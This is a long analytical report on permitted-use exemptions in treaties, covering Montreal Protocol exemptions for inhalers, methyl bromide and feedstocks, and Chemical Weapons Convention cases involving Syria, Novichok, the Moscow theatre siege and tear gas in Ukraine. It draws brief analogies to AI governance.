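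An exemption covers a named chemical, a fixed quantity and a fixed period. The government authorises the company to buy that quantity, but the company must find a willing supplier itself. By the following 31 January, the government must account for what it produced, imported and used. The members review the quantity every year and whether the use is still essential every two years. In an emergency, the secretariat can approve up to 20 tonnes between meetings.

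Russia's last application shows how the review worked. Russia asked for 212 tonnes of CFCs to make inhalers in 2014, and in May 2013 the medical committee recommended half of that, enough for six months. Russia then supplied more information, including on its search for existing stocks. The committee also learned that American owners of medical-grade CFCs planned to destroy them that November unless someone committed to buying them. It concluded that a six-month supply could put patients at risk, because Russia would not add more imported CFC-free inhalers to the list of free medicines on which many poor patients relied. It therefore recommended the full 212 tonnes, preferably from existing stocks, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Summaries of presentations by members of the assessment panels*.

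The members approved 212 tonnes of CFCs for Russia and 235.05 for China. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXV/2*, they noted "with concern" that Russia was late in converting its factories, and welcomed Russia's statement that it would not apply again. They encouraged both countries to use old stocks first but let them buy newly made CFCs.

The committee had little choice once patients had no affordable replacement. By delaying a transition, a government can create the need it later cites in its application. But Russia had to explain its delay in public and say when it would stop, which Japan never had to do for its whaling permits.

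### Asthma inhalers, from 10,000 tonnes to none

Older inhalers used CFCs to propel the drug into the lungs. In the late 1990s manufacturers used about 10,000 tonnes a year for around 500 million inhalers, or about 20 grams each, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)603* (1998). An industry article, *Succes for the Replacement of CFCs by HFCs in Pharmaceutical Aerosols*, also puts use at about 10,000 tonnes in 1997, the peak year, and at about 300 tonnes in 2013, a fall of 97 per cent.

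The estimates for the early years differ. The IPCC's *Safeguarding the Ozone Layer and the Global Climate System* (2005) gives 15,000 tonnes a year for 1987 to 2000 and less than 8,000 for 2001 to 2004. The Commission's figure is probably the better estimate of the peak because it dates from that period, while the IPCC table gives a single rounded number for 14 years. By either estimate, use fell by well over 90 per cent.

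By July 2014 only one country was still applying for exemptions, according to IPAC, a consortium of inhaler manufacturers. This was presumably China, since Russia had said it would stop. IPAC expected 2015 to be the last year of exemptions, and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2016) expected the remaining CFC use to end during 2016. The exemption is still available. The EPA's *Exemptions for Essential Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons for Metered-Dose Inhalers* explains that American law allows companies to apply, although every former essential use has moved to other products.

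Substitutes were the main reason for the fall. When developed countries banned CFCs in other aerosols in 1996, hundreds of millions of patients had no CFC-free inhaler to switch to. Manufacturers then reformulated their drugs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer, or as dry powders that need no propellant.

But substitutes did not displace the old inhalers by themselves. In November 1997 the British government told Parliament that the European Union would probably have enough alternatives within two to five years (Hansard, 1997). In May 1999 it again estimated two to five years, in almost the same words (Hansard, 1999). In a 2002 decision published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's members recorded their concern about "the slow transition" in some countries.

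The members responded by adding conditions, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Review of essential-use decisions* (2008) collects.

| Year | New condition |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Companies applying for CFCs must show that they are researching alternatives, and must help doctors and patients to switch |
| 1997 | Governments applying for CFCs must submit a national or regional transition strategy by January 1999 |
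| 2000 | A CFC inhaler approved after the end of the year no longer counts as essential unless that product passes the test itself |
| 2003 | Developed countries must submit a plan with an end date for CFCs in salbutamol inhalers, or receive no CFCs after their 2005 meeting begins |
| 2005 | No manufacturer may hold more than a year's supply |

The 2003 condition was probably the most forceful. A government without a plan for salbutamol, the most common drug for relieving asthma attacks, would lose its whole CFC allocation, including the share for inhalers containing other drugs.

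CFC supply was also running out. The European Union banned CFC production from January 2010, which ruled out the Spanish plant that was due to supply most developing countries, and TEAP (2009) could no longer predict where approved users would get their CFCs.

The effects of these causes are hard to separate. Enforcing the deadlines without substitutes would have been cruel, and the slow start suggests that substitution would have taken much longer without deadlines.

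### Where companies and governments resisted

The 1996 conditions suggest that the members worried about how companies would behave. Governments were to ask companies not to run misleading advertisements about either type of inhaler, and to take part in regulatory proceedings only out of "legitimate environmental, health and safety concerns". A company with a profitable CFC inhaler had an obvious reason to cast doubt on a competitor's replacement. But the conditions were only requests to governments, and they don't show how often companies misbehaved.

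National regulators had to decide when a product had been replaced. The American Food and Drug Administration proposed rules for this in March 1997 and, according to FDA testimony, had to explain them to a congressional subcommittee more than once. Anupam Jena and colleagues found in 2015 that privately insured Americans paid about $14 out of pocket for a salbutamol inhaler in 2004 and about $25 just after the CFC versions left the market, because cheap generics disappeared with them.

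MCTOC (2018), TEAP's medical and chemicals committee, concluded that the worldwide phase-out had caused no significant harm to health. This is consistent with the American prices, which show that a substitute can pass the test even if some patients pay considerably more for it.

The replacement propellants, HFCs, are also powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members extended the treaty to cover them. Manufacturers used about 11,500 tonnes of HFCs to make about 800 million inhalers in 2018. An HFC inhaler has about an eighth of the climate impact of a CFC inhaler, so the switch still helped, but the industry now has to change propellants again. By May 2026, one inhaler with a less harmful propellant had gone on sale, in Britain, according to TEAP (2026).

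### Aircraft fire extinguishers

The next essential-use application may come from aviation. Airliners carry halon 1301 to put out fires in their cargo holds, and for three decades they have relied on old and recycled stock. TEAP now expects that stock to run out around 2035, give or take four years. In July 2026, TEAP's *OEWG 48 2026 Progress Report* (2026) estimated the available stock at 4,170 to 9,296 tonnes and mentioned an essential-use nomination as one possibility.

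Inhaler factories stayed in one country, and their operators knew their annual needs. But aircraft refill their extinguishers wherever they land, so no single government can say how much halon its airlines will need next year. TEAP has therefore suggested that the members consider changing the application process.

A draft opinion from European regulators in March 2026 recommended restricting a broad family of fluorinated chemicals that includes the likely replacements for halon. It proposed a 12-year delay for hand-held extinguishers on aircraft but none for the mixture that might protect cargo holds. If the European Union adopts the restriction in this form, airlines could truthfully tell the treaty's members that they have no acceptable alternative to halon because another regulator has banned the replacement.

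### One fumigant under two rules

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that kills pests in soil, buildings and traded goods. The treaty restricts most uses but exempts quarantine and pre-shipment treatment. Quarantine treatment stops a pest that the importing country regulates, and pre-shipment treatment meets official requirements just before export. To allow any other use after their phase-out date (2005 for developed countries and 2015 for developing ones), governments had to apply for a "critical use" exemption. The applicant had to show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that no feasible alternative existed.

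This test is easier to meet than the one for essential uses, because a crop such as strawberries does not have to be necessary for health or safety. The reviewers still reduced most requests. In 2013 they considered the following nominations for 2015, in tonnes.

| Use | Requested | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry fruit, United States | 373.66 | 276.71 |
| Strawberry runners, Australia | 29.76 | 28.77 |
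| Strawberry runners, Canada | 5.26 | 5.05 |
| Dry-cured pork, United States | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Fresh dates, United States | 0.31 | 0 |

The reviewers rejected the request to use the gas on dates because growers already had effective alternatives. They accepted the request for pork because years of research had not found another way to kill the mites. For American strawberries, they thought growers could phase out the gas completely but allowed a three-year transition because state authorities had not yet accepted higher doses of a substitute. The Australian and Canadian growers had made little progress for several years, which suggests that a small, well-organised group of users can keep an exemption for a long time even under annual review.

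These uses eventually ended too. Worldwide consumption for the restricted uses fell from 64,420 tonnes in 1991 to 5,187 in 2011, and the number of nominations from developed countries fell from 116 in 2005 to five in 2013. Governments submitted the last nomination in 2025 and none in 2026.

Quarantine and pre-shipment use followed a different course. Governments reported 8,665 tonnes in 2012 and about 8,000 in 2024, though the trend in the latest year is uncertain. TEAP (2025) reported in November that use had risen by a quarter in 2024, to roughly 10,000 tonnes, but its May 2026 report gives the lower figure and mentions possible errors in some countries' data. On either figure, use under the exemption hasn't fallen much in 12 years, and the concentration of methyl bromide in the atmosphere has stopped declining.

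Quarantine is a harder problem, which explains part of the difference. An exporter can't switch treatments if the importing country insists on methyl bromide, and a missed pest can devastate crops. But the experts believe that alternatives exist for most pre-shipment treatment, which accounts for about 35 per cent of the total, or 2,800 tonnes a year. Much of that use would probably fail the critical-use test if users had to apply for an exemption.

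Some countries have cut their use anyway. China used about 300 tonnes a year on wooden packaging between 2012 and 2014 but only two tonnes in 2023, because it now treats the wood with heat. Japan has been removing pests from its quarantine list. Phosphine, another gas, already replaces an estimated 2,000 tonnes a year in shipments of New Zealand logs to China. Since the worldwide total has barely changed, increased use elsewhere has probably offset some of these reductions.

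The boundary of the exemption is also unclear. Many governments confuse quarantine with pre-shipment treatment, and the experts planned to review whether fumigating soil before planting, once the main restricted use, counts as quarantine. If governments have moved soil treatment into the uncapped category, the exemption has expanded to cover a use that was once restricted. Surveys have also found unreported uses that fit neither category.

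TEAP's 2026 report cites a 2024 estimate by Hu and colleagues that puts unexplained methyl bromide emissions in China at 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year, about as much as all the quarantine use reported worldwide. The source is still unknown. TEAP has suggested that members consider limiting the exemption to quarantine alone.

### Laboratories and feedstock

Laboratories use small amounts of banned chemicals as solvents and reference samples. Reviewers would have had too many applications to handle if each laboratory had applied individually, so the members granted a single worldwide exemption for 1996 and 1997 and kept extending it. They removed particular uses from the exemption once other methods existed. From 2002, for example, laboratories could no longer use new supplies to test for oil in water or tar in road surfaces, or to develop fingerprints.

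According to the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP reports*, the members extended the laboratory exemption in 2019 without an end date, and the experts now report on it only every four years. The main safeguard is the small quantity of chemicals that laboratories need. A similar research exemption for AI would be low-risk only if the permitted systems were also small.

The exemption for feedstocks, chemicals that a factory uses up to make other chemicals, is much larger. The Montreal Protocol excludes feedstocks from its definition of production, on the reasoning that a molecule destroyed in a reactor can't reach the ozone layer. Governments report the quantities but need no permission and face no limit.

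In 2024, parties to the Montreal Protocol reported 1,947,949 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals for feedstock, slightly less than the 1,965,768 tonnes of 2023. About half was HCFC-22, which factories turn into non-stick coatings and other fluorinated plastics. The tonnage used as feedstock has grown greatly since the early 1990s, but its total potential to damage the ozone layer was lower in 2022 than in 1993 because industry has moved to less destructive feedstocks.

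The feedstock exemption assumes that factories don't leak. If 0.5 per cent of the 2024 total escaped, emissions would be about 9,700 tonnes, close to what the world's inhalers used at their peak. The leak would do less damage than the CFCs in those inhalers, because HCFC-22 destroys roughly a twentieth as much ozone per tonne. But nobody has to show that leakage is low or that no alternative exists to keep using feedstock.

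Making HCFC-22 also produces HFC-23, an extremely strong greenhouse gas. Scientists measure more of it in the atmosphere than governments' reports can explain. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the members asked for more analysis and encouraged governments to share their measurements voluntarily, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The meeting's main results didn't include a limit on feedstock or quarantine use. The members also decided that the methyl bromide experts need to report only every two years.

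### The CFC-11 that nobody had reported

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was probably making CFC-11 again. Manufacturers had mainly used the chemical to blow the bubbles in insulating foam, and governments had reported almost no production since 2010. Its concentration in the air should have been falling steadily, but from 2012 it fell only about half as fast as before, which implied that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter.

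Old refrigerators and buildings still leak CFC-11, so Montzka's team checked whether faster demolition or changes in the winds could explain the rise in emissions. Neither seemed sufficient. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a northern source, and measurements in Hawaii suggested eastern Asia.

Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the location in 2019 using stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which record a spike whenever polluted air arrives from the mainland. They ran weather models backwards from each spike to estimate where the air had picked up the gas. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the worldwide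 increase, but the researchers could not locate the rest from the stations' data.

Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency had contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and in 2018 it reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. These interviews can't establish a national total, but they corroborate the air measurements and identify factories, which the measurements can't do.

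China denied that production on this scale was taking place but increased its inspections. The treaty's members commissioned an expert report on the emissions, TEAP (2019). By 2019 worldwide emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–2012 level, and emissions from eastern China had also fallen. Enforcement is the most likely reason, because the decline came so soon after the publicity.

The illegal producers operated outside the essential-use exemption and had never applied for one. The additional emissions alone were greater than the 10,000 tonnes that inhalers used at their peak, and the production behind them was probably greater still, because foam holds most of its gas for years. Meanwhile, the members were arguing over a few hundred tonnes for Russian and Chinese patients.

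The feedstock exemption may have helped the illegal producers of CFC-11 get raw material. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, another restricted chemical that plants may lawfully produce as feedstock. It is not clear how much of the illegal producers' supply was diverted from this lawful production.

Scientists found the problem by measuring the air, while governments' own reports had not revealed it. CFC-11 has no natural source, survives in the air for about 50 years and spreads around the world, so even a hidden factory raises its concentration enough for anyone with the right instrument to measure. Secretly training an AI model leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

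Even for ozone-depleting chemicals, monitoring has gaps. Delegates at the Kigali meeting discussed new monitoring stations in regions with few of them, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them. A new source of emissions in one of those regions would eventually show up in the worldwide average, but scientists might not be able to tell which country it came from. The delegates also failed to agree on stronger measures against illegal trade.

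## Permitted uses of toxic chemicals, 1993 to 2026

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997, permits or bans a toxic chemical mainly according to its purpose, as the biological treaty does with germs. Unlike the biological treaty, it also has lists of chemicals, limits in kilograms, and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. In 2023 its members finished destroying the stockpiles they had declared by then. But Syria hid part of its arsenal for more than a decade, poisoners have used nerve agents in amounts too small for inspectors to notice, and tear gas that police may lawfully own has been found in Ukrainian trenches.

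### A weapon by default

The general purpose criterion in Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention classifies toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them, as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities are consistent with it. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on living things. That includes chlorine, many painkillers and most pesticides, so much of ordinary industry and medicine is lawful only because of the exemption for permitted purposes.

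The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) lists the permitted purposes in the wording that the treaty kept:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
- protective purposes, meaning those directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
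- military purposes that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare;
- "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes".

The third purpose is there because many explosives and rocket fuels are poisonous, although armies use them to burn or explode.

Shells and bombs designed to do harm with such chemicals also count as chemical weapons. This part of the definition refers back to the chemicals, so a tear gas grenade can be a chemical weapon in an army's war stocks but not when police hold it for riots.

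### Schedules and ceilings

The convention supplements the purpose test with three lists, called schedules, which sort some chemicals by how dangerous they are as weapons and how much civil industry needs them. The schedules determine what a member must report and where inspectors routinely go. They do not define what is forbidden, since a chemical on no list is still a weapon if its holder intends it as one.

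The table gives yearly amounts per site. The reporting levels for Schedule 2 chemicals appear in the UK government's guide for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), and those for unlisted chemicals appear in guidance from NACWC.

| Category | Example | Report above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 g in research or medical laboratories; any amount elsewhere | same as for reporting |
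| Schedule 2, the drug BZ | an agent that causes delirium | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | amiton, a discarded pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | phosgene, used in making plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | most products of the chemical industry | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

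Thresholds are higher for chemicals with more common civil uses. The reporting threshold is lower for phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine because nerve agents contain phosphorus and often fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur. A plant that handles these elements is easier to convert to weapons production.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* permits Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective uses, a shorter list than for other chemicals, so a government cannot justify sarin as an industrial chemical or a police weapon. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It must make them at a single small-scale facility, with a few exceptions for smaller quantities.

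That facility may not run continuously. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. These limits lengthen breakout time, because a government that wanted hundreds of tonnes would first have to build another plant.

The one-tonne ceiling keeps countries from building a wartime arsenal under the exemption. Syria, by comparison, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But the ceiling doesn't prevent someone from using a small amount to commit murder. Roughly 10 milligrams of VX on the skin can kill an adult, so a tonne is in theory 100 million lethal doses. A limit on training compute would have the same weakness if a small AI model could do serious harm.

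Members have once loosened the Schedule 1 rules where they interfered with medicine. A government normally has to give 30 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on the schedule, is also a reference sample for medical and diagnostic tests, so members agreed that a country could send up to 5 milligrams for such tests and report it at the time of transfer. The amendment specifies the chemical, the purpose and the maximum quantity, which leaves little room to apply it more broadly.

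Inspectors can visit only some of the sites that members declare. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2024 and had a backlog at Schedule 2 sites (OPCW, 2024). Members have declared thousands of plants, so a plant that makes ordinary organic chemicals may wait years for a visit.

### A worked example: VX for testing protective suits

Suppose a defence laboratory wants to know how long a new suit keeps out VX, a nerve agent. It plans 500 tests using 20 milligrams each, 10 grams in total, and wants another 5 grams to calibrate instruments and repeat failed tests.

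Those 15 grams are a chemical weapon unless the laboratory can justify their purpose, type and quantity. The purpose is protective, the type is appropriate because soldiers might encounter VX, and the quantity is based on the number of tests. A request for 50 kilograms would still be far below the national ceiling, but it would fail because 500 tests could not justify that amount. The International Court of Justice compared Japan's whale catches with its research questions in much the same way.

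A hospital laboratory could make 15 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical such as VX for medical research without reporting it to the OPCW, because the amount is below the 100-gram limit. This exemption expressly excludes protective work. The drafters probably trusted defence laboratories less because their staff are more likely to know how to turn the chemical into a weapon.

The laboratory must therefore get its VX from the country's single small-scale facility, or become the one additional site that its government may approve for protective work. That site may make up to 10 kilograms a year. If it is new, the government must send the OPCW the site's location and a technical description at least 180 days before work starts. Each year the government reports what the site made, by what method, how much it used and why, and what it expects to make next year.

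Inspectors then check that the site makes no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, that it diverts none, and that the amounts are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". National law can add conditions. Under regulations published by the Department of Justice Canada, an individual needs a licence, which the authorities may grant only if the work is unlikely to endanger public health, the environment, international relations or national defence.

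These checks work well for controlling the material, but they do much less to control the knowledge gained from testing it. Tests that show how VX gets through a protective suit help suit designers, but they could also help someone plan an attack on people wearing those suits.

### Syria's hidden munitions

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes. The previous month, a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, had killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all of them.

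But Syria's declaration was incomplete. In 2020 the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for sarin attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017. al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concludes that Syria had either held back some sarin or made more. By October 2024 Syria had amended its declaration 20 times to acknowledge things it had left out, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group.

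In Syria, inspectors could point out contradictions for years without being able to resolve them. They had raised 26 issues since 2014, and 19 were still open in May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme.

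President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and a new government let inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*. The following month, Syria added a production facility, two storage sites and munitions to its declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August it destroyed 42 aerial bombs under OPCW supervision. The search continues, and in November inspectors identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA.

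Assad's government hid these munitions rather than claiming they were for medicine, research or defence, so a narrower exemption would have made no difference. A right to search undeclared sites might have helped if anyone had used it.

### Syria's chlorine

Chlorine was a different problem because Syria had no need to hide it. Waterworks use it as a disinfectant, and it isn't on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. As an element, it also doesn't count as an organic chemical, so no reporting threshold applies to it.

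In July 2020 the OPCW's governing council told Syria to declare its sarin and any chlorine "not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention". This wording applied the general purpose criterion to an everyday substance. Syria could keep chlorine for its water supply but had to declare whatever it held for attacks. Syria made no such declaration, which would have contradicted its denial of the attacks.

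The best-known case is Douma, where a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder onto the balcony of an apartment building in April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) reports that about 43 people died and more than 500 were injured. In 2023, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out the attack with chlorine. Syria and Russia denied it.

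The civil exemption therefore gave Syria the chlorine but not an excuse, since Syria never claimed that dropping the cylinders was lawful. Tighter rules on chlorine would have made it much harder to supply clean water and probably prevented few attacks, because each attack needs only a few cylinders. The purpose test made the attacks illegal, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had suspended any member's. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* attributes the suspension to findings that the air force had used both sarin and chlorine. Members restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026.

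### Novichok and the limits of a list

Novichoks are nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret in the 1970s and 1980s. None was on the schedules when the convention took effect. In March 2018 someone put a Novichok on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter survived, but Dawn Sturgess died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the poison. Britain blames Russian operatives and repeated this in November 2026, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Russia denies the accusation.

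The attack was illegal even though the chemical was not on any schedule, because murder is not a permitted purpose. But because Novichoks were unscheduled, the one-tonne ceiling and the Schedule 1 reporting rules did not apply to them. In November 2019 the members added Novichoks to the schedules by consensus, the first addition they had made. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands had proposed two families of Novichoks, and Russia had proposed a further chemical and a separate group of nerve agents.

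The additions took effect in June 2020. That August, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight, and OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent in his blood and urine that resembled the newly listed ones but was not listed itself. The purpose test still covered the new variant, which matters because chemists can alter a molecule faster than 193 governments can amend the annex.

Navalny died in prison in 2024, and Britain considers it highly likely that Russia killed him with epibatidine, a toxin first found in frogs. Epibatidine is also not listed on any schedule. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026, supports a draft decision to set up a network of laboratories that can identify such toxins.

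If Britain is right about Russia, these cases look like plain concealment. Russia declared in 2017 that it had destroyed its entire stockpile, and it has denied having a Novichok programme rather than describing one as defensive. The protective exemption still gave Russia an argument. In 2018 it pointed out that Western defence laboratories also worked with these agents, and the Czech president then said a Czech laboratory had made a small amount for testing. This shows that others could have had the chemical, but does little to explain why they would have used it on Skripal.

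### The Moscow theatre and the meaning of law enforcement

Law enforcement is the loosest of the permitted purposes. The convention doesn't define the term, and the word "including" before "domestic riot control" implies that it covers more than tear gas. Some countries execute prisoners with drugs, which made a narrow definition harder to agree on.

The reporting rules are also loose. Members must tell the OPCW the name and structure of each riot control agent they hold, but not the quantity. The convention defines these agents as unscheduled chemicals that quickly irritate or disable people and whose effects wear off soon after exposure. If police hold an unscheduled drug outside this definition for use on suspects, the government doesn't have to declare it as a riot control agent.

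In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. After three days, Russian special forces pumped an aerosol of powerful drugs into the building and then stormed it. About 130 hostages died, nearly all of them from the drugs, partly because rescuers had not arranged enough medical care. Russia's health minister said the aerosol was based on fentanyl, an opioid painkiller. British scientists later found two related drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil, on survivors' clothing.

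Russia had a reasonable argument that its use of the two drugs was lawful. Its forces were acting against hostage-takers in their own capital, and neither drug was on a schedule. The main counterargument is that the type and quantity did not suit a purpose that required keeping hostages alive, because nobody can control the dose in a large hall, and an amount that puts one person to sleep will stop another from breathing. A government that develops aerosol opioids for its police would also have a weapon its army could use.

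No member formally challenged Russia under the convention. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that using the gas had not in itself violated the right to life, but that the poor planning of the rescue had.

The members took 19 years to settle part of the question. In December 2021 they decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia voted against the decision. The members thereby narrowed what the clause permits without changing its text. But the decision covers only aerosols, and a state that voted against it could argue that a majority can't reinterpret the treaty on its behalf.

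In the Moscow case, Russia clearly benefited from a permitted purpose. It could defend the operation as police work, so it did not need to hide it, and no rule had required Russia to tell the OPCW beforehand that it had such an aerosol.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare". Tear gas rarely kills, but soldiers under attack cannot tell at first whether a gas is lethal, and they may respond with something worse. Troops can also use tear gas to make ordinary weapons more deadly. Russian drones have dropped gas grenades into dugouts and trenches to force soldiers into the open, where artillery or other drones can kill them, according to The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*.

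In November 2024 the OPCW confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench attacked on 20 September contained CS, a common tear gas, but it did not say who had used it. Two years later, Ukraine published its own investigation of the attack, conducted with technical help from the OPCW. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) describes it as the first to connect the gas to the Russian military. The investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows a drone dropping the tear gas grenade. They also traced grenades of that type from a state-owned Russian factory to a military arsenal and then to units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*.

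This is strong evidence for one attack, although a party to the war led the investigation. Ukraine's total of more than 14,000 attacks since 2022 is less certain. In one month of autumn 2024, its forces identified the chemical in only 15 of the 323 cases they recorded, because they had too few detectors. Some of the remaining attacks may have involved something other than tear gas.

Russia denies using chemical weapons. Its representative told the OPCW's annual conference on 24 November 2026 that Ukrainian forces regularly use riot control agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent, according to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reports that the next day 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop.

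The law-enforcement exemption made the stockpile easy to acquire. Russia may lawfully manufacture CS for its police, and it reports only the chemical's name, so outsiders could not see how many grenades it was making or where it was sending them. The exemption does not cover battlefield use, which the convention prohibits outright. If members had to report quantities and recipients, shipments to front-line units would at least contradict the declared purpose.

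### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention helps catch hidden work by letting any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused government can't refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The OPCW's secretariat cannot start an investigation itself (OPCW, 2025).

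As of July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). None appears to have requested one since. Greengarden discussed the idea of requesting one for Syria, and al-bab (2020) raised it for Russia after Navalny's poisoning, but no government acted on it.

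The OPCW says members have asked for other missions instead. Its experts have worked in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain under special mandates or at the host's invitation. Britain, for example, asked the OPCW to analyse samples after the Salisbury attack, and Germany did the same while Navalny was in hospital in Berlin. Such a mission can identify the poison without the suspect's cooperation, but it can't enter the laboratory that made it.

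A challenge inspection is also risky for the government that requests it. The accused state can keep inspectors out of a site for up to 108 hours after they land, which is long enough to clean a room where someone made a few grams of a toxic chemical. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state will call that proof of innocence. The requesting government may also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and it can expect a retaliatory request against one of its own sites. The United States weakened the procedure further in 1998, when Congress passed a law letting the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

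Many governments have not made the practical arrangements for inspections either. In May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 20 had given incomplete visa information or none. These gaps probably result from disuse more than they cause it, since a government could fill them in days if an inspection request seemed likely.

A challenge inspection might have been worth the political friction for a large hidden stockpile such as Syria's, but it would have been far less useful against a few milligrams of Novichok. The procedure may still deter some governments from building large secret plants, but it is impossible to tell because no government has requested an inspection.

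In late 2026 the main dispute was over who should assign blame for the use of gas in Ukraine. Britain and its allies wanted the OPCW to identify the perpetrators itself, as members had authorised it to do for Syria in 2018. Russia had little support in the organisation. On 24 November it failed for the fourth year running to win a seat on the Executive Council, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*.

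The OPCW is also short of money. Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the November conference that members owed about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget. She said she had asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December (TASS, *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*, 2026). She did not say how many routine inspections the pause would delay.

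## Which exemptions stayed narrow, and what explains it

Of the 16 exemptions in the table below, five stayed narrow: one for military help to Antarctic science, one for the most dangerous listed chemicals, and three under the Montreal Protocol. Two others have never been used. The other nine grew, stayed large, became disputed or helped a state do forbidden work. Weak demand for the forbidden thing explains more of these outcomes than any feature of the clauses, though the rules probably mattered too.

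The entries for substitutes, military value and outcome are judgements.

| Exemption | Who decides | Test | Ceiling | Inspection | Expiry | Substitutes | Military value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling convention, Article VIII | whaling state; a court in 2014 | scientific research | none | review on paper | none | partial | none | widened after 1986; unused since 2019 |
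| Antarctic Treaty, Article I: military support for science | each state | peaceful purposes | none | any station, rarely | none | partial | low | narrow |
| Madrid Protocol, Article 7: mineral research | each state | scientific research | none | ships only when loading or unloading | none | unclear | low | disputed |
| Outer Space Treaty: Earth orbit | each state | "non-aggressive" use | none | none | none | few | very high | widened |
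| NPT, Article IV: civil nuclear energy | each state | peaceful purposes | none | regular | none | imported fuel | very high | large, mostly peaceful; aided some covert programmes |
| NPT, Article V: peaceful explosions | a nuclear-weapon state | peaceful benefit | none | observers | none | ordinary digging | very high | never used |
| NPT safeguards: submarine fuel | mainly the state | non-explosive military use | none | suspended | when the use ends | partial | high | not yet used |
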